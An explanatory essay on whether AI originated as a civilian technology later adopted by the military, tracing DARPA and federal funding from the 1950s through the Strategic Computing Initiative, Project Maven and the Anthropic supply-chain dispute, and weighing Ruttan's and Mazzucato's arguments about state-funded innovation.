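# Is AI a Civilian Technology Adopted by the Military? The Counterevidence from DARPA, Federal Science Funding and the Entrepreneurial State

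## What it means to call AI a spin-on, and the case for doing so

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with making machines do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding speech, recognising objects in a photograph or working out a plan. Researchers founded the field in the 1950s, and since the 2010s it has grown into a large commercial industry. Armed forces now use its products to search drone footage, sort intelligence and choose targets faster. Officials and scholars often describe AI as a "spin-on", a technology that private firms built for ordinary customers and the military adopted afterwards. On this account, AI differs from nuclear power and the internet, which governments first funded for largely military purposes.

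In the 1960s ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, supported the first large AI laboratories. From 1983 to 1993 the agency, by then called DARPA, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar programme to build machine intelligence. Public money also helped pay for deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on data. Whether this history makes it wrong to use the usual description of AI as a spin-on, a civilian technology adopted by the military, depends on what "spin-on" means.

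### The terms and where they came from

A spin-off is a technology developed for the military that later finds civilian use, as the jet engine did. A spin-on is a technology developed for civilian use that the military later adopts. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, whichever came first. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), a review for DARPA, gives the example of imaging sensors, which are used in surveillance systems, video cameras and robots.

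Few people dispute that AI is dual-use. Knox (2020), in *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that a program trained to spot shoplifters in security footage could, with other training data, look for terrorist activity in drone video. People disagree about how AI came about, which is what the terms "spin-off" and "spin-on" describe, whereas "dual-use" describes only what a technology can do.

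The term "spin-on" dates from the 1980s and early 1990s, when American defence planners found that the makers of the best electronics no longer designed for them. According to Knox, defence contractors' share of the semiconductor industry fell from half in the mid-1960s to under a tenth by the late 1970s. One Pentagon official complained of having to use decade-old chips while Atari's video games had the latest. Meanwhile, weapons needed more and more electronics. Vogel (1989), in *Japanese High Technology, Politics, and Power*, put electronics at 6 per cent of the US defence budget in 1945 and 17 per cent in 1980.

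Much of the new supply came from Japan, whose share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28 to 45 per cent between 1978 and 1986. Vogel, then at the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy, a University of California research group, predicted that Japanese arms makers would benefit more and more from "spin-ons" out of consumer industry. He gave examples of civilian products with military uses. Paint that kept bridges from reflecting radar could go on stealth aircraft, and the light sensor in a Sanyo video camera could guide a missile. Some of these uses were only prospects, but the Pentagon already relied on Japanese memory chips.

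Richard Samuels, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later explained how a consumer industry could come to supply an air force. Japanese firms made integrated circuits for household electronics, and graphite fibre for tennis rackets and golf clubs, in very large volumes. According to Samuels (2006), in *Give & take*, they gained experience from this volume and raised their standards in response to fast-changing civilian markets, until they found that they could meet military specifications, often at lower cost. Friedman and Samuels (1993), in *How to Succeed without Really Flying*, thought that in the United States, by contrast, secrecy rules and specialised business practices had cut defence work off from the civilian economy so thoroughly that "spin-away" described it better than "spin-off".

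### Two claims in one word

Definitions of "spin-on" vary. Knox takes his from Jay Stowsky, another Berkeley researcher, whose 1992 paper *From Spin-Off to Spin-On* gave the shift its name. Stowsky's definition is the diffusion of technology from the civilian to the defence sector. White and colleagues describe a spin-on as the government's use of commercial technologies. A technology can meet one definition but not the other, because "civilian" means non-military while "commercial" means, roughly, non-governmental.

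Anyone who calls AI a spin-on may be making one or both of two claims. The civilian-origin claim is that people developed AI for purposes other than war. The private-origin claim is that companies, investors and philanthropists, not taxpayers, paid for it.

Suppose a university researcher trains a program to read handwriting on a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian US government agency that funds research. A company turns the program into a product, and years later the Army buys it. The grant was public money, so it counts against the private-origin claim. But it came from a civilian agency for a civilian purpose, so it doesn't count against the civilian-origin claim, and the program is still a spin-on. An ARPA grant for the same work would have counted against both claims. If venture capitalists fund a start-up to design a drone for the Army, the drone's origin is both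 private and military.

The Japanese case shows why the distinction matters. Japan's lead in optoelectronics, the technology of devices that convert between light and electrical signals, was among Vogel's main examples of civilian strength with military uses. Yet the Ministry of International Trade and Industry provided 6 billion yen, about a third of the research funds, for a joint laboratory where nine companies worked on the underlying materials. One of the examples that gave "spin-on" its meaning was therefore a civilian technology developed partly with public money. Evidence that governments paid for some of AI is not enough to show that AI isn't a spin-on in this older sense.

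### The case as its holders put it

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, has argued about as strongly as anyone that AI originated in private companies. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway that is "almost exclusively coming from the private sector". He credited nuclear weapons and space technology to the government because, although companies may have done the work, the government was "cutting the check".

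That aside supplies a test. If a technology's origin depends on who paid for it, not on who employed the engineers, then the same must be true of AI, and every stage of its development that a public agency paid for counts against the claim. Buchanan was speaking about the systems that firms now release and how slowly the government puts them to use, and he did not go through AI's history stage by stage.

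He expected defence and intelligence officials to object that they have worked on AI for a long time and funded a good deal of AI research in the 1980s. He replied that the pressing matter is how fast the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can get a new model from Google or Anthropic into their daily work, including classified work, and how far they will redesign that work around it. He compared this redesign to factory owners having to rebuild their plants around engines and electricity.

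This answer is persuasive about adoption, because an agency that paid for research forty years ago gains nothing from it on the battlefield if it cannot use this year's model. It is incomplete about origins, since it does not dispute that the government paid. Buchanan hinted at a stronger argument when he recalled a line from President Biden's national security memorandum on AI about a paradigm shift "within AI" as well as towards it. If the AI of the 1980s and the AI of today are different technologies that share a name, then funding for the older one is little evidence of where the newer one came from. That argument depends on who funded neural networks, the line of research that led to deep learning.

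Knox defends a more cautious version of the civilian-origin claim. He grants that the military, chiefly through ARPA, paid for early AI research in the 1950s and 1960s, but argues that the technology was then too immature for what officers wanted and that the Pentagon had to wait for Silicon Valley. He concludes that AI "in the twenty-first century" is best understood as a spin-on, and gives three main reasons. First, the Pentagon turned to private companies from the start of its present AI effort in the early 2010s. Second, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then the Pentagon's head of AI, said that commercial products already existed for most of the problems his staff had found. Third, the newest advances came from technology companies and research universities, with the traditional arms makers well behind.

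This version is limited to one century, so earlier military funding falls outside it. That makes it hard to refute, but also narrows it to a claim about who leads now. The mention of universities supports the claim of civilian origin more than the claim of private origin, because university laboratories often run on government grants.

### Dartmouth, 1956

Some evidence for the spin-on view comes from the field's origins. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, planned a summer workshop on machine intelligence with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. They applied to the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, which gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses. Companies paid for their own staff. The workshop met in 1956, and historians usually date the field from it. The National Research Council's *Funding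 a Revolution* (1999) concludes that the concept of AI originated in the private sector. It reports that private philanthropy and industry also paid for much of the research that led up to the meeting, including Shannon's work at Bell Laboratories, where he wrote two papers on chess-playing machines in 1950.

They added in the same sentence that the growth of the field depended largely on public investment. Some of the work presented at Dartmouth already had public funding. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported there on their work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many regard as the first successful AI program. The Air Force had paid for almost all of that work. IBM soon lost interest, and an internal report of about 1960 recommended strongly against broad support for AI. The $7,500 Rockefeller grant is good evidence about who paid to launch the idea,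 but not about who paid to make it work, which took decades and far more money.

### Who pays and who supplies today

The evidence on present-day funding favours the private side much more clearly. In the summer of 2018, Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S.* reported that private investors already provided the large majority of American AI funding. In the same article, Will Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, warned that private backers wanted results in about three years, whereas long-term fundamental research had always been the government's job. Private investors can therefore provide most of today's funding while still building on research the government paid for.

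Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build today's leading models, and the Pentagon is one customer among many. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in July 2026, counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine notable AI firms' work for the Defense Department. That is a small part of a military budget of nearly $1 trillion, and because it is contract money, it doesn't show how much the Pentagon spends on research.

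Some in the industry trace this position to a 1993 dinner where the Pentagon told the heads of the big arms companies to expect deep and lasting cuts. Mergers then reduced more than 75 firms to five, while a new generation of Silicon Valley companies grew up selling to consumers and other businesses. By the 2010s the Pentagon was courting these newer companies. It opened an office in 2015 to bring in commercial technology, and a year later it set up an advisory board under Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that defence contracts had built up Silicon Valley in the first place, which the industry tends to leave out.

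Project Maven shows what buying from such companies involves. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to apply computer vision, software that identifies objects in images, to drone video its analysts could not keep up with. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, recounts that commercial software could already label the motorbikes and baskets in a film scene. Google won an early contract but did not renew it after a revolt among its employees. The Marine colonel in charge had wanted Google to build a digital battlefield map on which an officer could click a dot to target it. He took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which built the Maven Smart System. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a type of mission, now has it.

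The computer vision that Maven began with fits the description of a spin-on, but the Maven Smart System fits it less well, even though Maven is often cited as a plain case. Palantir built the system for use in war, at a Marine officer's request. The company is private, but it took about $2 million in its first round of funding from In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies, and has sold to those agencies and the military since at least 2008. Maven is therefore better evidence that the Pentagon depends on private suppliers than that those suppliers sell it civilian technology.

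Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer example, because its Claude models are general-purpose products with a large civilian market. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, but the two sides then disagreed over terms. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon remove a company's products from its systems and keep them out of defence work.

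Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

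A month after the February designation, Manson still described Claude as one of the tools speeding up American targeting decisions against Iran, and its removal was still under way in September. The delay shows the military's dependence on a supplier. This dependence is central to the judges' reasoning, because a company that controls the design of its model can change what the model will do for the armed forces. But the Pentagon can shut out one of its suppliers, which shows that it depends on the industry more than on any single firm. Neither the dependence nor the power to exclude a supplier shows who paid for the research that made Claude possible.

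## What the Pentagon paid for, from the first AI laboratories to 1993

The Air Force was paying for AI research before ARPA existed. In 1951 Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, became a consultant to RAND, a think tank the Air Force had set up shortly after the Second World War. There he met Allen Newell, and in 1955 the two began trying to simulate human thought on a computer. With Clifford Shaw, a RAND programmer, they wrote the Logic Theorist, the theorem-proving program that Newell and Simon took to Dartmouth in 1956. It ran on the Johnniac, a computer the Air Force had also paid for. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, Shaw was responsible for fitting the program into the machine's tiny memory.

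The sums stayed small for some years. The Air Force and the Navy's research office paid for most of Newell and Simon's work until the early 1960s, including the General Problem Solver of 1957, which used rules of thumb to attack many kinds of puzzle. In the same year John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, started an AI project at MIT through a spoken agreement with the head of an electronics laboratory that depended on military money. He gave them a room, a secretary, a keypunch machine and two programmers, and in return they supervised some of the laboratory's mathematics students.

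### ARPA's laboratories

The scale of Pentagon funding changed in 1962, when ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) to fund research on computing. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who had worked on air defence and wanted people and computers to think together. IPTO concentrated its money on building up a few strong centres, first MIT and Carnegie, then Stanford after McCarthy moved there in 1963. In 1966 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened a centre to develop machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment". Its researchers built a robot called Shakey, which required basic research on planning, language and machine vision.

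Project MAC at MIT was mainly for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but according to the National Research Council about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget went to AI. That was roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Rockefeller Foundation's single grant for the Dartmouth workshop. Newell later said that nothing like ARPA's support had been in his group's "wildest imaginings".

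In 1964 Licklider argued that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to learn what is happening and issue orders. He and his successors funded work on problem solving, theorem proving, language and pattern recognition under the heading of command and control.

In practice, the researchers did much as they liked. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) quotes Newell recalling that he and his colleagues described their plans to ARPA only in general terms, and that once the grant arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". Licklider seems to have reviewed MIT's proposal for Project MAC without outside advice, and he later returned to MIT to run the project.

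Congress tightened these easy terms in 1969, as opposition to the Vietnam War grew. The Mansfield Amendment limited the Pentagon to research of "direct and apparent" use to a military function. Communications of the ACM dates the restriction to 1973, but the National Research Council and Roland and Shiman tie it to the 1969 amendment. Congress repealed the amendment within about a year, but the Pentagon kept the rules it had written to comply. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name, making it DARPA.

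Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO at the time, recalled that his office then wrote its submissions to Congress on AI to stress the possible impact rather than the theory. His account is a reason to be careful with official statements of military purpose, because officials had to supply one whatever the researchers were doing. The pressure went beyond wording after George Heilmeier took over DARPA in 1975. He complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon", and demanded milestones and products. At the start of the 1970s, about 60 per cent of IPTO's money went to basic research and 40 per cent to applied research. By the end of Heilmeier's two years, those shares had roughly reversed.

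### When the military paid for almost everything

Military funding may prove little about AI, since the armed forces paid for so much else. A column in Communications of the ACM puts the military share of federal research and development funding in the 1950s at about 80 per cent and concludes that AI was "not exceptional". In that decade IBM earned more from custom military systems than from its new lines of standard computers. The column's author sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. McCarthy, who had grown up in a communist family, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s while ARPA was funding his laboratory.

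None of this supports the claim that AI has a private origin. If the Pentagon paid for most federal research, it paid for AI too, so the AI of the 1960s came from the government by Ben Buchanan's test.

The objection better supports the claim of civilian origin. If military agencies were funding most kinds of academic research, their support for a project is weak evidence of its purpose. A richer civilian agency might have funded the same people to do the same work, but no such agency was ready to do so. The National Science Foundation had no directorate for computer science in the 1950s and 1960s and made few grants for computing research, while ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. The early laboratories would probably have been much smaller without ARPA, even if the armed forces had little influence on their research agenda.

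ARPA's money mattered less once the field was established. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, while DARPA was tightening its terms. But the laboratories ARPA had built up still dominated the field. Of the nine invited papers at its international conference in 1977, six came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy or researchers trained in Simon's line.

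Some of the work also reached civilian users. McCarthy designed the programming language LISP for AI research at MIT, with help from Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. Its methods for managing a computer's memory automatically influenced later commercial languages such as Java. Expert systems, programs that reason from rules written with the help of human specialists, had more mixed funding. The first, Stanford's DENDRAL, worked out the structure of organic molecules. It began in 1965 with a grant from NASA, the civilian space agency, which hoped to analyse samples on other planets, and ARPA then funded it too. In 1980 a Carnegie Mellon researcher delivered an expert system to the Digital Equipment Corporation that matched computer parts to customers' orders, and by the mid-1980s the company estimated that it was saving $40 million a year.

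### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

Results like that helped persuade DARPA to try something much larger, the Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI). Roland and Shiman trace it to four causes that came together in the early 1980s. First, Robert Kahn, who had run IPTO since 1979, believed that chips, new machine designs and AI were all ready for rapid progress and could together produce intelligent machines. Second, President Reagan wanted to spend more on defence. Third, in October 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation programme, a ten-year state effort to build computers with human-like intelligence. Fourth, Kahn had a partner in DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, who knew how to sell Kahn's idea.

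Japan's part in this makes the SCI harder to classify, because the money came from the defence budget but some of the people who voted for it were thinking about trade. Many members of Congress found the Japanese programme more alarming than the Soviet Union, fearing the loss of an industry. Kahn also wanted both a strong commercial computer industry and better weapons.

Kahn drew his plan as a pyramid. Shared facilities, such as networks and a service that made chips for researchers, formed the base. The next levels up were microelectronics, then computer architecture, mainly machines with many processors working at once, and then AI, which covered vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Progress at each level was supposed to make the next one possible, up to machine intelligence at the top. Kahn did not want to promise particular products, and he liked to say that asking for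 them in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find.

Cooper thought Congress would never pay for a pyramid. He wanted a product for each service: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" to advise Air Force pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. According to a history by the Good Science Project, Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager, helped choose the three by asking what the research was likely to deliver and what would intrigue the services. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly recruited computer scientist, rewrite the plan. In her version, the applications set the requirements for the AI, the AI for the computers, and the computers for the chips.

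The new plan depended on researchers making breakthroughs on schedule. It estimated that the land vehicle would need an expert system of about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) cost $1,000,417,775.68, according to DARPA records that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. That sum covers chips and computers as well as AI, but the effect on AI research was still large. The National Research Council reports that total federal funding for AI research, including the SCI, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. In 1988 the Pentagon supplied about 95 per cent of the money for applied AI research. Its share of funding for basic AI research fell from 73 per cent in 1984 to 59 per cent in 1988, as civilian agencies nearly tripled their own spending.

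### What the money bought

Expert systems were the most important part of the AI plan because all three applications needed them. They were also one of the plan's two great disappointments. DARPA wanted a general-purpose "shell", a program with the reasoning already built in, to which users could add the rules for any subject. It hired two Californian start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which had both grown out of the work of Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist behind DENDRAL. Each made useful components, but neither could combine them into a shell that worked for any subject.

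Teknowledge's contract also shows how military funding could hinder civilian use. General Motors, one of the company's main investors, insisted on software written in the widely used C language. Teknowledge had written its shell in LISP, and its second DARPA contract did not allow it to spend the money on translating the shell into C. The company eventually converted the program with other funds but could not sell it commercially.

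Computer vision was the other disappointment. Researchers could not find a method that reliably turned the millions of data points from a camera into a coherent picture of a scene. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle, which depended on such a method. This failure supports part of Knox's argument that the Pentagon had to wait for Silicon Valley. Although DARPA had paid for computer vision in the 1980s, the Pentagon went to Google for Project Maven.

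Work on speech and language went much better, and Roland and Shiman judge that it met or exceeded its 1983 goals. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, adds that both technologies came into military and commercial use, which makes them the SCI's clearest spin-offs.

The pilot's associate came close enough to working that the Air Force took an interest. In March 1988 Lockheed showed a version in a simulated cockpit that dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evading attack. It needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. Faster computers were on the way, but the project ended in the early 1990s without a system that pilots could use. The Navy did receive two working expert systems for planning and analysis.

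The best-known success was DART, a program for planning military transport and supplies. It came out of the SCI's later work and was not one of Cooper's three products. American forces used it in the Gulf War of 1991. Roland and Shiman report that people say DART's contribution to the war justified everything the SCI had spent on AI. This claim is best read as a sign of how highly the military valued the program.

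They conclude that the SCI failed "for want of connection". Kahn and Cooper had promoted it as a single system, but its parts were never integrated. DARPA's managers tried at least eight times to impose a management scheme, and budget cuts from late 1985 made coordination harder still. Around 1990 the agency turned to high-performance computing for scientific problems and dropped the goal of machine intelligence. The historians had reasons to be irritated, because DARPA commissioned their work and later withdrew its funding, and they complain of poor access to records. But their praise for the speech work and for DART suggests that they did not set out to condemn the programme.

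In *Computer technology*, his 2003 review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic judged the SCI less harshly as a whole but was less encouraging about its civilian results. He thought it "misleading" to call the programme a failure, since it mixed research with development and no single measure suited both. He could find few civilian spin-offs so far. His main example was Thinking Machines, a private company that built computers with thousands of processors and was the SCI's most celebrated product. Public money supported the development of these computers and then paid for nearly all of them, as about 90 per cent went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Alic was writing ten years after the SCI ended, and he warned that complex technologies take a long time to mature.

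### The van that learned to steer

The NAVLAB project at Carnegie Mellon, formerly the Carnegie Institute, looks more important now than it did in the SCI years. The university used the NAVLAB, a converted Chevrolet van, as its own test vehicle for work on the land vehicle, and kept it running after DARPA cancelled the larger project. Most of the university's programs for steering the van relied on hand-written rules for finding the road. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) described a program that learned to steer from examples.

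ALVINN was a neural network, a set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Its 1,217 input units received a coarse video image of 30 by 32 points, an even coarser reading from a laser range finder, and a signal for whether the road had last looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. The input units fed a middle layer of 29 units, which fed 46 output units. Forty-five of the output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van steered in the direction whose unit was most active.

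Pomerleau trained the network by back-propagation, which compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers and adjusts each connection to reduce the error. Collecting enough photographs of real roads in all conditions would have been hard, so he wrote a program to generate artificial ones and trained the network on 1,200 of them. On new artificial images, the network chose a direction within two steps of the correct one about 90 per cent of the time.

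ALVINN then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus, in autumn sunshine, at half a metre per second. The university's best hand-built program steered about as accurately and went twice as fast, though on a more powerful computer. The larger difference was in labour, since training took half an hour once the image generator existed, whereas the hand-built programs had taken many months to design and tune. Nobody told ALVINN what to look for. When Pomerleau trained it on roads of a single width, its middle units came to respond to whole roads in particular positions, but when the widths varied, they responded to the edges. One clear limit was that it tended to waver between the two branches at a fork.

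The report's acknowledgements list the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and, separately, the SCI, but not how much each paid. The SCI's contribution came through a contract entitled "Road Following", which an Army laboratory supervised. Three of these four sources were military, and the National Science Foundation was a civilian public agency. DARPA had also funded much of the early research on the Warp, the Carnegie Mellon computer on which Pomerleau trained the network.

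Buchanan hints that today's AI is a different technology from that of the 1980s, but deep learning usually relies on back-propagation, as ALVINN did, so in this case money from the older effort reached the newer kind of AI. One van cannot show that the SCI produced deep learning, and Pomerleau was applying a training method that others had already developed. DARPA had not planned this result either. It had focused its AI programme mainly on expert systems, and it supported ALVINN because it was paying a university to solve a practical problem and the researchers were free to try more than one approach. As late as 2002, Roland and Shiman mentioned neural networks only in passing, as an idea that had influenced the SCI and faded before the initiative ended.

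## Mazzucato and Ruttan on the state as a source of new technology

The SCI's speech software and the van at Carnegie Mellon are only two cases from one programme, which also paid for several failures. Two economists have tried to generalise from a wider range of cases. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) argued that the American military had been central to some of the most important technologies of the past two centuries. Mariana Mazzucato drew on his work in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) to make a broader claim about governments.

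### Six technologies and the Pentagon

Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota best known for his work on agriculture, came to the subject reluctantly. He realised only after publishing a book on technology and growth in 2001 how many of its examples involved military agencies. He wrote that the issue had been "sitting there in plain sight".

Ruttan thinks long-run growth depends on general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of an economy and prompt further inventions. In an October 2006 lecture with the same title as his book, he credited electricity with about half of American productivity growth between 1910 and 1960, and computers, chips and related technology with about half since the early 1990s. But such technologies take decades to become profitable, and few private investors can wait that long. Much of the gain also goes to other firms that build on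 the technology. In the cases he studied, military and related agencies paid during those decades. He concludes that without these agencies the commercial versions would have arrived much later.

Ruttan's book covers six cases: interchangeable parts and mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. In *Military Procurement and Technology Development* (2005), he argues that without the military, nobody would have developed nuclear power, and the other technologies would have come later.

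Ruttan defines "defense-related" spending broadly, including NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission. Both were civilian agencies, although the commission also made nuclear weapons. Some of his evidence that technologies had military origins is therefore better evidence that they had government origins.

### How the military became the first customer

Ruttan pays particular attention to procurement, the government's purchase of goods. A new device is usually expensive and unreliable at first, so few ordinary customers buy it and its makers get little practice producing it. An army that badly needs the device will buy it anyway. As orders accumulate, manufacturers learn to make it better and more cheaply, which economists call a learning curve. Eventually the price falls far enough for civilians to buy it.

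Semiconductors also developed with military funding and purchases. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better components for communications equipment. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of the laboratory's transistor development. It also paid for a large transistor factory and subsidised others at General Electric, Raytheon, RCA and Sylvania. The military wanted more than one supplier for each component, which brought in new firms and spread the skills needed to make them. In 1960 military and related buyers still accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales.

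The Air Force's SAGE air-defence system did something similar for computing. IBM built 54 computers for it, and about 700 of the roughly 1,200 programmers then in the United States worked on it. The project led directly to American Airlines' computerised booking system.

Ruttan's procurement argument applies more strongly to the chips and computers that AI runs on than to AI itself, because the Pentagon bought far fewer AI programs than transistors. He mentions AI only briefly, alongside software, as a field where the military supported fundamental research and the training of computer scientists.

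### Computers without the Cold War

Civilian customers might eventually have provided a market for computers. In the book's second appendix, Ruttan tried to estimate how long that would have taken by writing an imaginary history of computing in which the Second World War and the Cold War either never happened or had no effect on commercial technology.

| Event | What happened | Ruttan's imaginary history |
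|---|---|---|
| First electronic digital computer demonstrated | 1940 | 1940 |
| Transistor invented | 1947 | 1947 |
| Electronic computers on sale | by 1952 | 1960 |
| Integrated circuit invented | 1958 | 1968 |
| Message processor for linking computers in a network | 1969 | 1992 |
| Web browser invented | 1990 | 2002 |
| Personal computers spread rapidly | from the early 1980s | 2004–2006 |
| Computers measurably raise productivity | from the early 1990s | 2010 |

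The first two inventions keep their dates because a university researcher and a private laboratory made them without needing a military customer. The delays come later, when somebody has to pay to turn an invention into a product or a network. This pattern is consistent with Ruttan's account of procurement, but the table is not evidence for it, since he chose the dates and calls them "clearly subjective". He based them on his reading of historians, some of whom thought that computers would have arrived roughly a decade later without the war effort.

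In one entry of Ruttan's imaginary history, the National Science Foundation starts paying in 1985 for software that lets different kinds of computer communicate. Ruttan has removed the military but left a civilian government agency to do part of its work, and he does not discuss what this implies. Even if his dates are right, they show at most that the internet would have arrived later without the military, not that private companies would have built it alone.

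### Mazzucato and the iPhone

Mazzucato argues that private investors tend to wait when a technology is very new, because nobody can calculate the odds that it will pay off. Even venture capitalists, who specialise in young companies, usually want to sell their stakes within a few years. Public agencies have often paid for this early stage, and in her account they also chose which problems to work on and brought researchers and firms together.

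Mazzucato concludes that the usual economic case for public research is too modest, since it limits governments to correcting market failures, for example when a firm would underinvest because its competitors could copy the results. She thinks governments also create and shape markets, and calls a government that does this an "entrepreneurial state". She argues that because taxpayers carry much of the risk, they should receive more of the reward, perhaps through royalties or shares in the companies that benefit.

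Mazzucato's best-known example is the iPhone. She argues that Apple's talent lay in design and in combining technologies developed partly with public money, including the internet, satellite positioning, the touchscreen and the voice assistant Siri. Ruttan's history supports part of this list. ARPA built the network that became the internet, and the Air Force developed the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose first experimental satellites went up in 1978.

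Siri is the part of the example closest to AI. In 2003 DARPA awarded an initial $22 million to SRI, the Californian institute that had built the robot Shakey, to lead a project called CALO. The project was meant to produce a software assistant that would organise a user's work and learn from experience, and its name recalled the Latin word for a soldier's servant. SRI set up Siri as a separate company in 2007. Private investors put in about $24 million, Apple bought the company in April 2010, and Siri appeared on the iPhone 4S in October 2011.

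Siri is therefore largely a spin-off, and a recent one, which counts against the idea that military funding mattered only to the AI of the 1960s. But private investors, rather than DARPA, financed the consumer product, and without them Siri might have stayed a research project.

Mazzucato's wider evidence is relevant mainly to the claim that AI originated in the private sector, because she gives civilian agencies such as the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, much the same role as DARPA.

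### Would it have happened anyway?

Mazzucato and Ruttan both give good evidence that public agencies funded the technology. It does not follow that without this funding the technology would have appeared much later or never. Most of the serious criticism of the two books concerns this inference.

Mazzucato also claims more than Ruttan does. *Is war necessary for economic growth?* (2015), a Nintil post by the blogger José Luis Ricón, quotes her summary of Ruttan, that government investment was "the engine behind almost every" general-purpose technology of the last century. Ricón preferred Ruttan's book, of which he had read three chapters, partly because Ruttan writes of slower progress without the state, whereas Ricón takes Mazzucato to mean no progress at all. Her summary also broadens Ruttan's subject from the military to government in general, and from six chosen cases to almost every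 case.

A record of who paid for a successful invention leaves out the people who were about to succeed without that money. In 1898 the War Department gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aircraft. It crashed, and in 1903 the Wright brothers flew one that they had paid for themselves. If Langley had succeeded, Nintil points out, it would have been easy to say that the government invented the aeroplane. Doubters could then have cited the Wrights' flight only as a hypothetical.

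In *Review article*, Jurgen Brauer (2007), an economist who studies war and peace, applies similar doubts to each of Ruttan's cases. He calls the book's standard of evidence low and its account of the internet "no more than an assertion" at the crucial point. J. C. R. Licklider published his ideas about people and computers working together in 1960, two years before ARPA hired him, and Brauer finds it inconceivable that he would have dropped them without ARPA. Scientists would still have wanted to share data between their computers. Brauer asks whether we would not have an equally good internet if Congress had given the money to the National Science Foundation in the late 1950s.

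He also suspects that military money did harm. A very large buyer can commit an industry to a design that suits soldiers, and everyone then invests in that design and neglects the alternatives. His example is the airship, which had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914 but was too easy to shoot down. Brauer complains that Ruttan never applies this idea to his own cases, but Ruttan does apply it to nuclear power. American utilities adopted a type of reactor that the Navy had first chosen for submarines, and he thinks the industry has been stuck with it ever since.

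Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, thanked Brauer for his review without answering it point by point. The paper does offer a theoretical reason to expect delay, taken from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Suppose one firm makes chips and many others make products that use them. Better chips make it worthwhile to invent new products, and new products make it worthwhile to improve the chips. But each firm keeps only part of the benefit from its inventions, so each invests less than would be best for all of them, and innovation comes "too little, too late".

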